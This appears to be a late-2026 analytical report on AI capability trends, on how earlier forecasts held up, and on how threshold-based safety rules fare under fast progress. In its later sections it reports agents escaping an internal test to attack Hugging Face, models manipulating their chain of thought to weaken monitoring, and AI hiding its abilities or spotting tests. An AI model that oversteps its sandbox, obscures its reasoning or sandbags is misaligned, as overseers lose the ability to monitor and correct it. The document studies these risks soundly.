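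The internal figures also show that Anthropic's public models were two to three months behind its internal ones. An internal model in August had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which came out in November. On the capability index, internal models passed Fable 5.2's score between August and September. If Anthropic had released its best November model straight after Fable 5.2, the public would have seen a gain of 6.9 points at once, more than in either of the previous two Fable updates.

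### OpenAI's faster-falling loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' loss on the company's internal code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's follow-up.

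The fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra is large by past standards and would have taken more than six years at the old rate. It looks much smaller when expressed as a probability. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability its models give to the correct next token has risen from 41% to 47%, and nobody knows how much ability those six percentage points add.

Part of the change could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. The set of test code is small, and the chart may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a different way of dividing text into tokens after GPT-4. But that switch came years before the break, so it can't easily explain a change in February 2026. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact but doesn't rule it out.

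The more convincing explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. Its pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If so, the old trend was unusually flat and the new one is unusually steep, because OpenAI put two years of improvements into a few models.

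At the two fitted rates, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.19 between late 2022 and November 2026, an average of 0.047 a year. Its pace since February is about 3.3 times that average and seven times the earlier rate. Anthropic's loss kept falling in 2024 and 2025, and its pace roughly doubled in 2026. The companies use different test data, so only the changes in pace are comparable. Those changes suggest that much of the sevenfold increase is specific to OpenAI.

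If OpenAI was only catching up, the fast decline should end once the company has used the delayed improvements. The decline hadn't clearly ended by November, when an unreleased model reached 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AI help with research could make the decline last longer. Results from a few more models should make it easier to tell these explanations apart.

The Epoch index and METR's own capability index show no break when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. Techkoll reports a possible explanation from METR, which is that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens when they write out their reasoning. From 2024, OpenAI's models got much better at this while their loss barely changed. In 2026, more of the progress may have come from pretraining, which would mean that the source of progress changed more than its overall pace. METR published this as a preliminary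 idea, but it fits the figures for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 well.

### The mathematical results of 2026

An OpenAI system produced the Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, and an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. In early December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the shapes of spaces. The main result has a proof in Lean, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Measured by the number of famous problems solved by AI, progress jumped from almost none to several within three months.

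Steady improvement could produce that pattern. Suppose a proof needs 200 correct steps, a system makes 100 independent attempts, and a proof checker such as Lean picks out any that succeed:

| Mistakes per step | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| 4% | 0.03% | 3% |
| 3% | 0.2% | 20% |
| 2% | 1.8% | 83% |

Halving the error rate from 4% to 2% turns a problem the system would almost certainly fail to solve into one it would probably solve. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so extra attempts help less than this suggests. But mathematics is unusual in that one success is enough and a computer can check for it.

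Mathematicians had also built up a backlog of open problems over more than a century before the first good enough system arrived. Such a system can solve in weeks every problem that was slightly out of reach of the previous one. The number of problems solved depends on the size of the backlog and how much computing power the company used on it, as well as on how much better the system was.

AI solved easier problems first, as one would expect if ability had been rising steadily. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. By January 2026, mathematicians using GPT-5.2 had settled a few of Paul Erdős's smaller open questions. The Navier–Stokes result came eight months later. Someone who looked only at famous problems would have missed these earlier signs.

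The trend in time horizons fits less well. An Olympiad contestant has an average of an hour and a half per problem. If the length of mathematical task that AI could do had doubled every 3.6 months from that level in July 2025, it would have reached about 22 hours by September 2026. Experts had spent far longer than that on Navier–Stokes. Either AI's mathematical ability grew much faster than METR's software trend, or human hours are a bad measure of how hard such problems are for AI. Lewis's argument favours the second, because human time rises so steeply with difficulty that a modest gain in ability can cover a very wide range of hours.

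OpenAI's models may have made a real jump in ability. gw guesses that the system behind the Navier–Stokes proof was GPT-6.2 Astra or a model that shared its pretraining, which would place it in the period when OpenAI's loss was falling fastest. But it is more likely that ability rose steeply over several models until it passed the level needed for open problems, because the broad indexes show no break at the time and easier problems had been solved earlier. Settling this would require running each of OpenAI's recent models on the same open problems with the same computing power, and counting the failures as well as the successes.

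### Which jumps matter

A jump that comes from changing the test is an artefact. If the curve bends because METR replaced its short tasks with long ones, no agent has become better. The same is true if an index rises faster because its designers added benchmarks that suit the latest models.

Jumps caused by all-or-nothing scoring are different, because some work really is all-or-nothing. An employee can fix a report in which one paragraph in ten is wrong, so partial credit is fair, and the office tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied improved gradually. But a 50-step attack on a computer network fails if any essential step fails. The rise in the attack's success rate from 0.5% to 60% is what matters to the network's owner, even though each step became only slightly more reliable. The error rate per step is still useful as a warning, because it halves between Models A and B, while success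 on the whole attack rises only from 0.5% to 8%, which a small test could easily miss.

When a company holds back several generations of a model, the jump at release doesn't reflect a jump in research progress, but customers, rivals and governments still have to deal with all the new abilities at once. Catching up also has real effects, but it is a poor basis for a forecast. OpenAI's loss fell quickly in 2026 and its models improved as a result, but a company can catch up on the same two years of delayed improvements only once. Similarly, a backlog of open problems can produce a burst of results that slows down when the problems within reach run out, even if the models keep improving.

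Lewis advises replacing general claims about capability with specific ones wherever possible. For computer security, he suggests looking at recorded incidents, insurance premiums and tests of what models can break into. These measures also have faults, but a doubling of successful break-ins would matter whether or not any capability index had jumped.

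## How forecasts made since 2021 have turned out

Another advantage of specific claims is that people can check them later. Since 2021, several forecasters in this debate have predicted what AI would be able to do by a certain date, some with probabilities. By December 2026, events had settled a fair number of these claims, though not the biggest ones.

### Two forecasts from 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT came out. It is a year-by-year story rather than a list of probabilities, so nobody can properly score it, but it ties many details to specific years. He expected companies to turn large models into entertaining but erratic chatbots in 2022, excitement to peak in 2023, and developers to train no substantially bigger models in 2024. He expected AI assistants to finally work for serious economic tasks in 2026, with start-ups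 and the stock market booming but the world economy not yet growing any faster.

This forecast was very close for one made five years ahead, including on when the assistants would arrive. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) dates the change to December 2025, when tens of thousands of programmers found they could leave Claude Opus 4.5 to do significant projects on its own.

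Kokotajlo was wrong about some of the ways AI would develop. He expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, and assistants to grow out of that work. But Meta's Cicero program ranked in the top tenth of players in an online Diplomacy league in 2022, and today's agents came instead from training language models on code and other tasks with checkable answers. He also expected the internet to divide into territories with their own AI-driven propaganda and censorship, which hasn't happened on anything like that scale. Although his forecast looked bold in 2021, it was too cautious about AI's ability to do research. For 2026, he predicted useful assistants, but no AI that proves famous theorems or leads a quarter of a company's AI research.

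The other forecast from that year, a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky, did include probabilities. They bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this less than 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. An AI won gold in July 2025, at the last Olympiad the bet covered.

Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold about twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result favours his view by about two to one. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano's view by only about 1.1 to one (92% divided by 84%). But both thought gold was unlikely, and the way it happened looks more like Christiano's view of progress. A Google DeepMind system had come within one point of gold the year before, although it took up to three days on some of the problems.

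### The 2023 dialogue

*AI Timelines* (Habryka, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2023) records a three-hour written discussion between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil in November 2023. Their median forecasts for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs were 4, 13 and 40 years away, or late 2027, 2036 and 2063, respectively. None of these dates has arrived, so it is too early to tell whose forecast is closest, but all three also described what they expected along the way.

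AI has advanced much faster than in the typical future Erdil described. He thought AI might win Olympiad gold in about five years, and it took 20 months. He thought a single AI company might earn around $30 billion a year after ten years. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's revenue was running at an annual rate of $47 billion by May 2026, two and a half years after his forecast. By April 2025, Erdil had moved his date from 2063 to about 2045.

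Kokotajlo wrote out a short scenario in six stages, and all three gave the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 that they would hold if each stage came true:

| Stage | Date in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A model better than GPT-4 that can use a computer screen | Early 2024 | 50% | 28% | 6% |
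| 2. The same model, trained as a general-purpose agent | Mid-to-late 2024 | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A bigger model in better software | Early 2025 | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions treat the agent as a co-worker, and AI researchers get about twice as much done | Mid-to-late 2025 | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does basically all the research inside its developer | Early 2026 | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligence | Mid-to-late 2026 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

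Kokotajlo later judged that the world had reached roughly stage 4, a few months behind schedule. Stage 5 is now most of a year late, since Claude leads only about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. But he has said that the scenario was a thought experiment and that he expected AGI about a year later than it appears there. The percentages also assume that each stage arrives on time. Cotra's 75% allowed more than two years for the last steps, so she wasn't committed to a 75% chance of AGI by 2027 once stage 4 arrived late.

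Soon afterwards, Kokotajlo and Erdil found a more practical test. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't write code, but he has many ideas for machine-learning experiments. The test was when he could carry out most of them with AI assistants instead of engineers, while he designed the experiments and interpreted the results. By Kokotajlo's account, he thought this would probably happen within 4 years, and Erdil thought it probably would not happen within 15 years.

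Kokotajlo's forecast has almost a year left, and it looks very likely to be right. OpenAI's agents already finish many research tasks of a few hours without help, and he could ask for changes when one failed. The main doubt is whether someone who can't read the code would notice an error in an experiment that still produced plausible numbers.

The three also disagreed about how much AI would need to improve at learning unfamiliar things. Erdil said he would move substantially towards Cotra and Kokotajlo's views if an AI trained only on other kinds of video game could play its first shooting game decently after an hour's practice. Cotra leaned slightly towards thinking AI would not gain this ability within a decade, but she thought developers could manage without it by training a system directly on engineering until it had instincts for code, much as a grizzly bear has instincts for catching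 salmon.

So far Cotra seems to have been right. Wiblin saw no progress on the supposed obstacles people were discussing in 2025, such as models' inability to keep learning on the job, yet the agents became useful. His best explanation is that developers used more data and computing power, and the models made fewer mistakes.

### Faster on benchmarks, slower at booking flights

Around the time of the *AI Timelines* dialogue, Cotra started a programme to fund tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected the best models to reach the top of such tests in two to three years. In comments on the dialogue about a year later, she wrote that they were on course to do so in a year to a year and a half, about twice as fast.

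She had made the opposite mistake about consumer products. She expected an agent that could book flights, reserve restaurant tables and do simple shopping well enough for her to use it. She thought this would come before agents could do programming tasks of more than an hour, but the programming came first. She said that if the consumer agents had arrived on time as well, her timelines would have been as short as Kokotajlo's.

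She had made an error of that kind before. In the dialogue, she said the AI products of 2023 were about as good as those she had naively imagined for 2021. By the middle of 2026, millions of people were using general-purpose agents, but Wiblin describes trials in which AI managers still struggled to run a real café and a real shop.

Anthropic's forecast may also prove too early. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explained why its author was sceptical. The forecast no longer looks far-fetched in mathematics. But models still showed weak judgment about research in METR's November tests, and only a few months remain for AI to reach Nobel level in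 most other disciplines.

### What 2,778 researchers expected

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. It asked them when each of 39 tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do the task within a year if the laboratory chose to.

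Three of the coding and research tasks had at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. They are the first three rows here, and the rest are the ones that researchers expected to take longer:

| Task, without further human help | Even chance by | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write short, readable Python programs for simple algorithms | 2028 or earlier | Met |
| Build a website that takes payments, from a specification | 2028 or earlier | Met |
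| Download a language model and fine-tune it to score better on a benchmark | 2028 or earlier | Met |
| Find and fix a security flaw in a widely used open-source project | 2033 or earlier | Met |
| Replicate a good machine-learning paper | 2035 | Unclear |
| Carry out a study and write a paper good enough for a top machine-learning conference | 2042 | Unclear |
| Routinely think up and prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 | Partly met |
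| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Met |

The short-term answers were sound. Models could arguably write the Python programs before the survey took place. A website with a payment page is a small job compared with some of the programs Cotra lists. For example, agents wrote an imperfect C compiler that would have taken a person weeks or months. Agents at AI companies also run many experiments more complicated than fine-tuning a model. In a 2025 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, autonomous systems found 18 unknown security flaws in real open-source software and wrote patches for 11.

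The surveyed researchers' long-term forecasts for mathematics were far too late. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026, about 24 years before the date by which they had given such a result a 50% chance. The survey's milestone for publishable theorems is stricter because the AI must also decide what to prove, and the open problems that OpenAI's model settled had been posed by people.

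The researchers also got the order of advances wrong. They expected a robot to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house by about 2040, ten years before AI could solve a famous mathematical problem.

Part of the error may come from how the questions were framed. Half of the participants estimated when a task would have a given probability of being feasible, and the other half estimated the probability that it would be feasible after a given number of years. For AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's answer was 17 years and the second group's was 34. The published date, 2047, combines the two. If the gap was similar for the Millennium problems, the first group would have said about 2042, still 16 years too late.

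Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the published dates also depend on judgment calls about how to turn each person's answers into a curve and how to combine the curves. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, so the combined date can be 2050 even if hardly anyone thinks 2050 is the likely year, because some expect the event soon and others in a century.

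Researchers have sometimes expected AI to progress faster than it did. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in the journal version of the study (2025), compare the answers with those from a 2016 survey and find that the forecast dates had moved later for 15 of the earlier survey's 18 tasks. Levermore (2023) checked the 2016 forecasts against events and found that progress had been faster than researchers expected in text and coding, but slower in games and robotics. But between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for AI that beats people at every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year in the previous six years.

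### Forecasts of the time horizon

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought there was a reasonable case that AI would progress very fast that year, with the best models reaching a time horizon of about eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt therefore cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and expected fairly steady progress for the next year or two.

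He expected the horizon to double every 170 days and reach two working weeks around the start of 2028. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-5's horizon was about three and a half hours. At his rate, it would have reached about seven and a half hours by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours. The difference is within the margin of error, but METR has since estimated a doubling time of about 110 days. If the horizon has grown at that rate since February, it is reaching two working weeks about now, a year earlier than he expected.

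Greenblatt overestimated AI progress in 2025, lowered his expectations, and then underestimated progress in 2026. He had also written that full automation before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough that departed from the trend. The AI Futures Project now expects a continuation of recent progress to produce a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Cotra's forecast went out of date even faster. On 14 January 2026, she predicted the longest time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The best model then managed about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by December, and she raised this to 24 in case recent growth was faster. She gave a 20% chance that the figure would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40.

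Three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Its estimated time horizon of 12 hours was still below her forecast, but one more doubling in the remaining ten months would reach it. Cotra noted that METR's tests had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. In March she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

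It is hard to say which of her forecasts was better, because METR's tests became unreliable above 16 hours. If the horizon doubled every seven months from 12 hours in February, it would reach 32 hours in December, well within her original range. Doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to about 80 hours, above that range but below her revised guess. To reach 100 hours, it would have had to double every 3.3 months.

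### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts have moved in both directions. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the *AI 2027* scenario followed Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, and that his median had slipped later by the time they published it in April 2025. It kept slipping for the rest of that year and then turned round:

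| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The superhuman AI researcher is the more demanding milestone, so the dates have moved even more than the table suggests.

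Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They switched to METR's newer tasks, added recent models and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, more than a third of the total shift. It reflects his revised opinion of what a time horizon means, which measurements could not settle.

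The largest error came in the autumn. In August 2026, the group used its model to forecast how much AI would be speeding up AI progress. In November, it inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues report that even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. In April, they had thought that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Measured by the speed-up, the real world was now five months ahead of the scenario.

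The group looked for the fault in the model's settings and structure but reached no firm conclusion. The measurement may be partly at fault. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and at 1.3 times, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24. The group mostly doubted the forecast, but a forecaster who gives something a 4% chance and then sees uncertain evidence that it has happened should doubt both the forecast and the evidence.

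### Why the forecasts missed

Most of the recent forecasting errors seem to come from a change in the rate of progress. Greenblatt and Cotra both extended a trend that then became steeper, which could explain their errors without any single system having jumped several years ahead. Cotra had noticed that growth might have sped up, but she added only four hours to her forecast to account for it. Opus 4.6 may still have been a jump, since the interval for its time horizon is so wide, but later models kept improving quickly.

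Some surprises came instead from AI's abilities crossing a threshold. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade of work. Two months later he described them as a powerful alien tool. Wiblin doubts that the technology changed as abruptly as opinion did. The Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, and agents' mistakes eventually became rare enough that delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it yourself. A similar threshold probably explains much of the survey's error about mathematics.

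Other forecasts failed because they put tasks in the wrong order. Cotra expected agents to book flights before they could program for an hour, and the surveyed researchers expected AI to wire a house before it could prove great theorems. The forecasters seem to have ranked tasks by how hard they are for humans, when it mattered more whether a computer could check the answer.

Kokotajlo's rule in *AI Timelines* fits this record fairly well. He argued that people tend to underestimate how long a plan will take when they imagine it as a series of steps, but that there is no reason to add the same delay to a trend on a chart. He applied this rule to his own median. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, so he doubled the wait and said 2027. Since then, events have come later than his step-by-step scenario predicted, while progress has been faster than Greenblatt's and Cotra's extrapolations predicted.

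Vague wording caused fewer clear misses, but it makes several forecasts impossible to settle. One participant in the dialogue warned that the six stages would be hard to judge, and people could still argue about whether stage 4 came in 2025 or 2026. Erdil predicted that the term "AGI" would also become too vague to be meaningful, as AI met some definitions and not others. That may be his most accurate forecast so far.

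### Whether these forecasters are a fair sample

The forecasts that are easiest to score come from an unrepresentative group of people. Cotra, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project publish numerical forecasts for the near future and later check them. Someone who expects little from AI for 30 years rarely has reason to predict next year's time horizon, so sceptics make fewer forecasts that can soon be proved wrong. Forecasters also tend to choose coding and mathematics, where AI has improved fastest. They would look too optimistic if they were judged mostly on forecasts about home robots.

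AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) is more representative, but only 15% of the researchers with working email addresses responded, and about 250 people answered the question about each task. Grace and colleagues found no sign of a strong bias in who took part. However, people who worked in industry were less likely to respond, so the researchers closest to the newest systems may be missing.

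The recent errors by Greenblatt, Cotra and the AI Futures Project are also closer to one error than to three independent ones, because they all reflect the same acceleration in 2026 and all three forecasts rely heavily on METR's data.

How accurate these forecasts look also depends on when they are scored. In October 2025, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic in several ways. The fast progress Greenblatt expected had not appeared, Kokotajlo's predicted dates were moving later, and Cotra was still waiting for an agent to book her flights. Wiblin prepared a video explaining why timelines had lengthened, but opinion had reversed by the time he published it.

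In his July 2026 follow-up, he may instead have overestimated revenue. He reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for combined annualized revenue of more than $200 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI had reached about $50 billion by late November, so Anthropic would need about $150 billion to reach that total, more than three times its rate in May.

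## What smooth, sudden and accelerating progress each mean for preparation

Most of the recent forecasts were wrong because the pace of AI progress changed. Such changes also affect how long companies and governments have to prepare for stronger systems.

Many safety rules require a developer to add stronger safeguards once tests show that a new model has passed a set threshold of ability. How well this works depends on how quickly models go from that threshold to the ability people are worried about.

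### How much warning a threshold gives

Suppose a rule triggers when a model reaches a time horizon of 40 hours, and the feared ability needs a horizon of about 330 hours. The gap between them is

log₂(330 / 40) ≈ 3 doublings

| How the time horizon grows | Warning |
|---|---|
| It doubles every 7 months | 21 months |
| It doubles every 3.6 months | 11 months |
| The first doubling takes 3.6 months, and each one after that takes three quarters as long as the last | 8 months |
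| One model goes from below 40 hours to above 330 | None |

The actual warning time would probably be shorter. If a company finishes a new model every three months, the trend may have passed 40 hours almost three months before any model shows it. Regulators who see only released models would lose another two or three months of warning if companies withheld their best models for that long, as Anthropic did in autumn 2026.

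Measurement error could shorten the time to prepare even more. The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the central estimate. If a model's horizon were measured at 40 hours but was really 5.5 times as long, it would already be 220 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would leave about two months to prepare.

At that rate, starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the best models would have reached 40 hours around August. But METR's tests were unreliable above 16 hours until it added longer tasks in November, so for about three months nobody could have shown that the rule should apply.

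A regulator can also work backwards from the time that safeguards take to prepare. If they take L months and the horizon doubles every d months, the trigger should be no higher than 330 / 2^(L/d) hours:

| Time needed to prepare | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 180 hours | 100 hours | 41 hours |
| 12 months | 100 hours | 33 hours | 5 hours |
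| 24 months | 31 hours | 3 hours | 5 minutes |

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, work on a safeguard that takes two years to prepare has to start when models can handle tasks of about three hours. The best models passed that point in 2025, so someone should already be working on it.

### Learning from weaker systems

If progress is smooth, people can study a problem in a weak system before they meet it in a strong one. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, makes this argument in *Continuity Assumptions*, a 2022 online essay. He distinguishes a real jump in ability from progress that is continuous but so fast that it looks like a jump from a distance. Continuous progress always produces intermediate systems, such as an AI that tries to deceive people but is bad at it.

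Kulveit thinks in-between systems help because developers probably get more than one try at alignment, and because they can align a system about as capable as themselves and then use it to help align the next one. In his example, developers keep testing a model during training on tasks that reward deceiving them. If its abilities grow continuously, it won't go from very bad at deception to dangerously good at it in a single training step, so the developers can see the results getting worse and slow down or stop.

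Something like this happened in July 2026. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during internal cybersecurity tests and turned an outside service into an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, the incident was a useful warning of the problem while the agents were still too weak to do much harm.

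OpenAI also has a threshold rule like the one in the example, which requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At this level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that the company's Astra model might reach this level. By 1 September, after more tests, the company had concluded that it did, according to *Path to Astra*.

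The rule worked in that OpenAI recognised the ability and acted on it. But only two weeks separated the August announcement from the conclusion, and OpenAI both built the model and judged whether it had passed the threshold.

OpenAI explicitly bases its approach on the expectation that AI progress will be continuous. According to *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company used to expect a single moment when AI went from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now expects AI to become more useful step by step, with the first AGI as just one step.

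The document draws opposite lessons from the two views. If progress is discontinuous, a developer can only practise for the jump by treating today's systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, which it initially withheld because it feared malicious uses. If progress is continuous, a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI therefore favours "iterative deployment", releasing a series of gradually stronger models so that it can see how people use and misuse them and so that society has time to adapt.

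Even if progress is smooth, though, a lesson from one model may not apply to the next, and safeguards can weaken. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company can rely on this less and less, because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning and are getting better at manipulating what they do write.

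Kulveit also warns that continuous progress isn't necessarily safe. Even if developers aligned each AI almost perfectly, people could still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood.

### What "approximate continuity" means at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI abilities won't make large jumps relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go into them. This assumption doesn't limit how fast abilities grow over time. If automated research packed a year's research effort into a month, a year's progress in that month would still count as continuous.

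They think this is manageable because AI would also do much of the safety work. If abilities advance twelve times as fast, a safety team has a twelfth of the time to study each advance and needs twelve times as much labour to study it equally well. AI could supply that labour, but only if it is as useful for safety research as for making models more capable. That is far from certain, because checking whether a model is honest is much harder than checking whether a training script runs faster.

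The assumption lets DeepMind prepare for abilities that seem likely in the next few generations of models, instead of for arbitrarily powerful AI. It also allows for some surprises, provided that they are:

- **not too large:** a model doesn't go from completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step
- **not too frequent:** the company can afford to deal with the few that happen
- **not too general:** the sudden improvement affects one narrow ability, so weaknesses elsewhere limit what the model can do with it.

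Shah and colleagues searched research on emergent abilities and found only a few cases in which models went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. These included GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems and GPT-4 on a test chosen because language models tended to do badly on it. Both of these jumps followed an increase in computing power of roughly tenfold or more, which is rare between one model and the next. On most tasks with a reported jump, the gain was no more than 50 percentage points.

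This is reasonable evidence that the largest jumps are rare, but dangerous surprises are still quite possible. The paper cites a study whose predictions of average scores across a tenfold increase in computing power were off by up to 20 percentage points. A model that developers expect to succeed at 30% of attacks might succeed at 50%. Shah and colleagues also point out that someone outside the company could discover a technique that makes an already released model much more capable, suddenly giving users abilities that were never tested for safety.

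Safety margins have to be wider when progress is less predictable. A company can rush out new safeguards after an occasional surprise, but Shah and colleagues consider this too expensive as a general strategy. If progress were completely unpredictable, they think adequate protection would be economically infeasible.

### If continuity fails

After a jump in ability, a developer has only the safeguards it prepared beforehand. Its earlier tests may also have been falsely reassuring, because a model too weak to deceive its testers will look honest whether or not it is.

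Critics of Kulveit's essay argued that smooth progress, if fast enough, is no better than a sudden jump. One commenter imagined a new training method that takes an AI from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours. Systems in between would exist, but nobody would have time to learn from them. The commenter actually expected the change to take a year or two, but thought the extra time would make little difference, because the safety problems would have no easy solutions and competition would rule out a pause.

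Kulveit replied that an AI able to learn so fast would probably have impressive predecessors. Its developers could also choose to stop training at about human level, perhaps because they had learned from an earlier, smaller disaster to watch for danger. Another commenter objected that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving at that level until it was strong enough to stop hiding.

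The events of 2026 partly support Kulveit. A fairly harmless incident led OpenAI to tighten its monitoring and security, and several weeks later the head of a rival company called for a slowdown. But competition is still the main reason companies give for not stopping on their own, as the first commenter expected.

Another objection is that a developer can't test whether an AI would seize power by giving it a real opportunity to do so. The first real opportunity will come when people are using the system, so its circumstances will change abruptly however gradually its abilities grow. Realistic simulations would help, but a capable model might recognise them.

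The two companies differ on what to do if the assumption fails. OpenAI admits it could be wrong about how progress will unfold, and says it might test a model only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release the tools and technologies the AI develops instead of the AI itself. Its earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, said the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms began to outweigh the benefits.

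Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough change in how people build AI would force them to fundamentally reconsider their approach. But a company surprised by a jump in AI's abilities may not have time to make a new plan.

OpenAI's list is more practical, but it mostly covers decisions about release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so limiting customers' access would not have stopped them. A company preparing for a jump has to contain a model from the start of training, before anyone knows what it can do.

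### When there is warning but little time

If progress accelerates, problems still appear in weaker systems first, but people have less time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by imagining that the events of the past century had happened in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

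Technology can speed up even if the people and institutions that have to manage it don't. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology advanced ten times as fast, those 15 days would contain as much change as five months do now.

Gusev and Bernal Neira also argue that universities and journals take years to change, so a policy designed for today's models will take effect only after newer ones have replaced them. They recommend that these institutions decide now how to respond to specific future abilities. A journal, for example, could decide what it will do if AI reviewers become as reliable as human experts.

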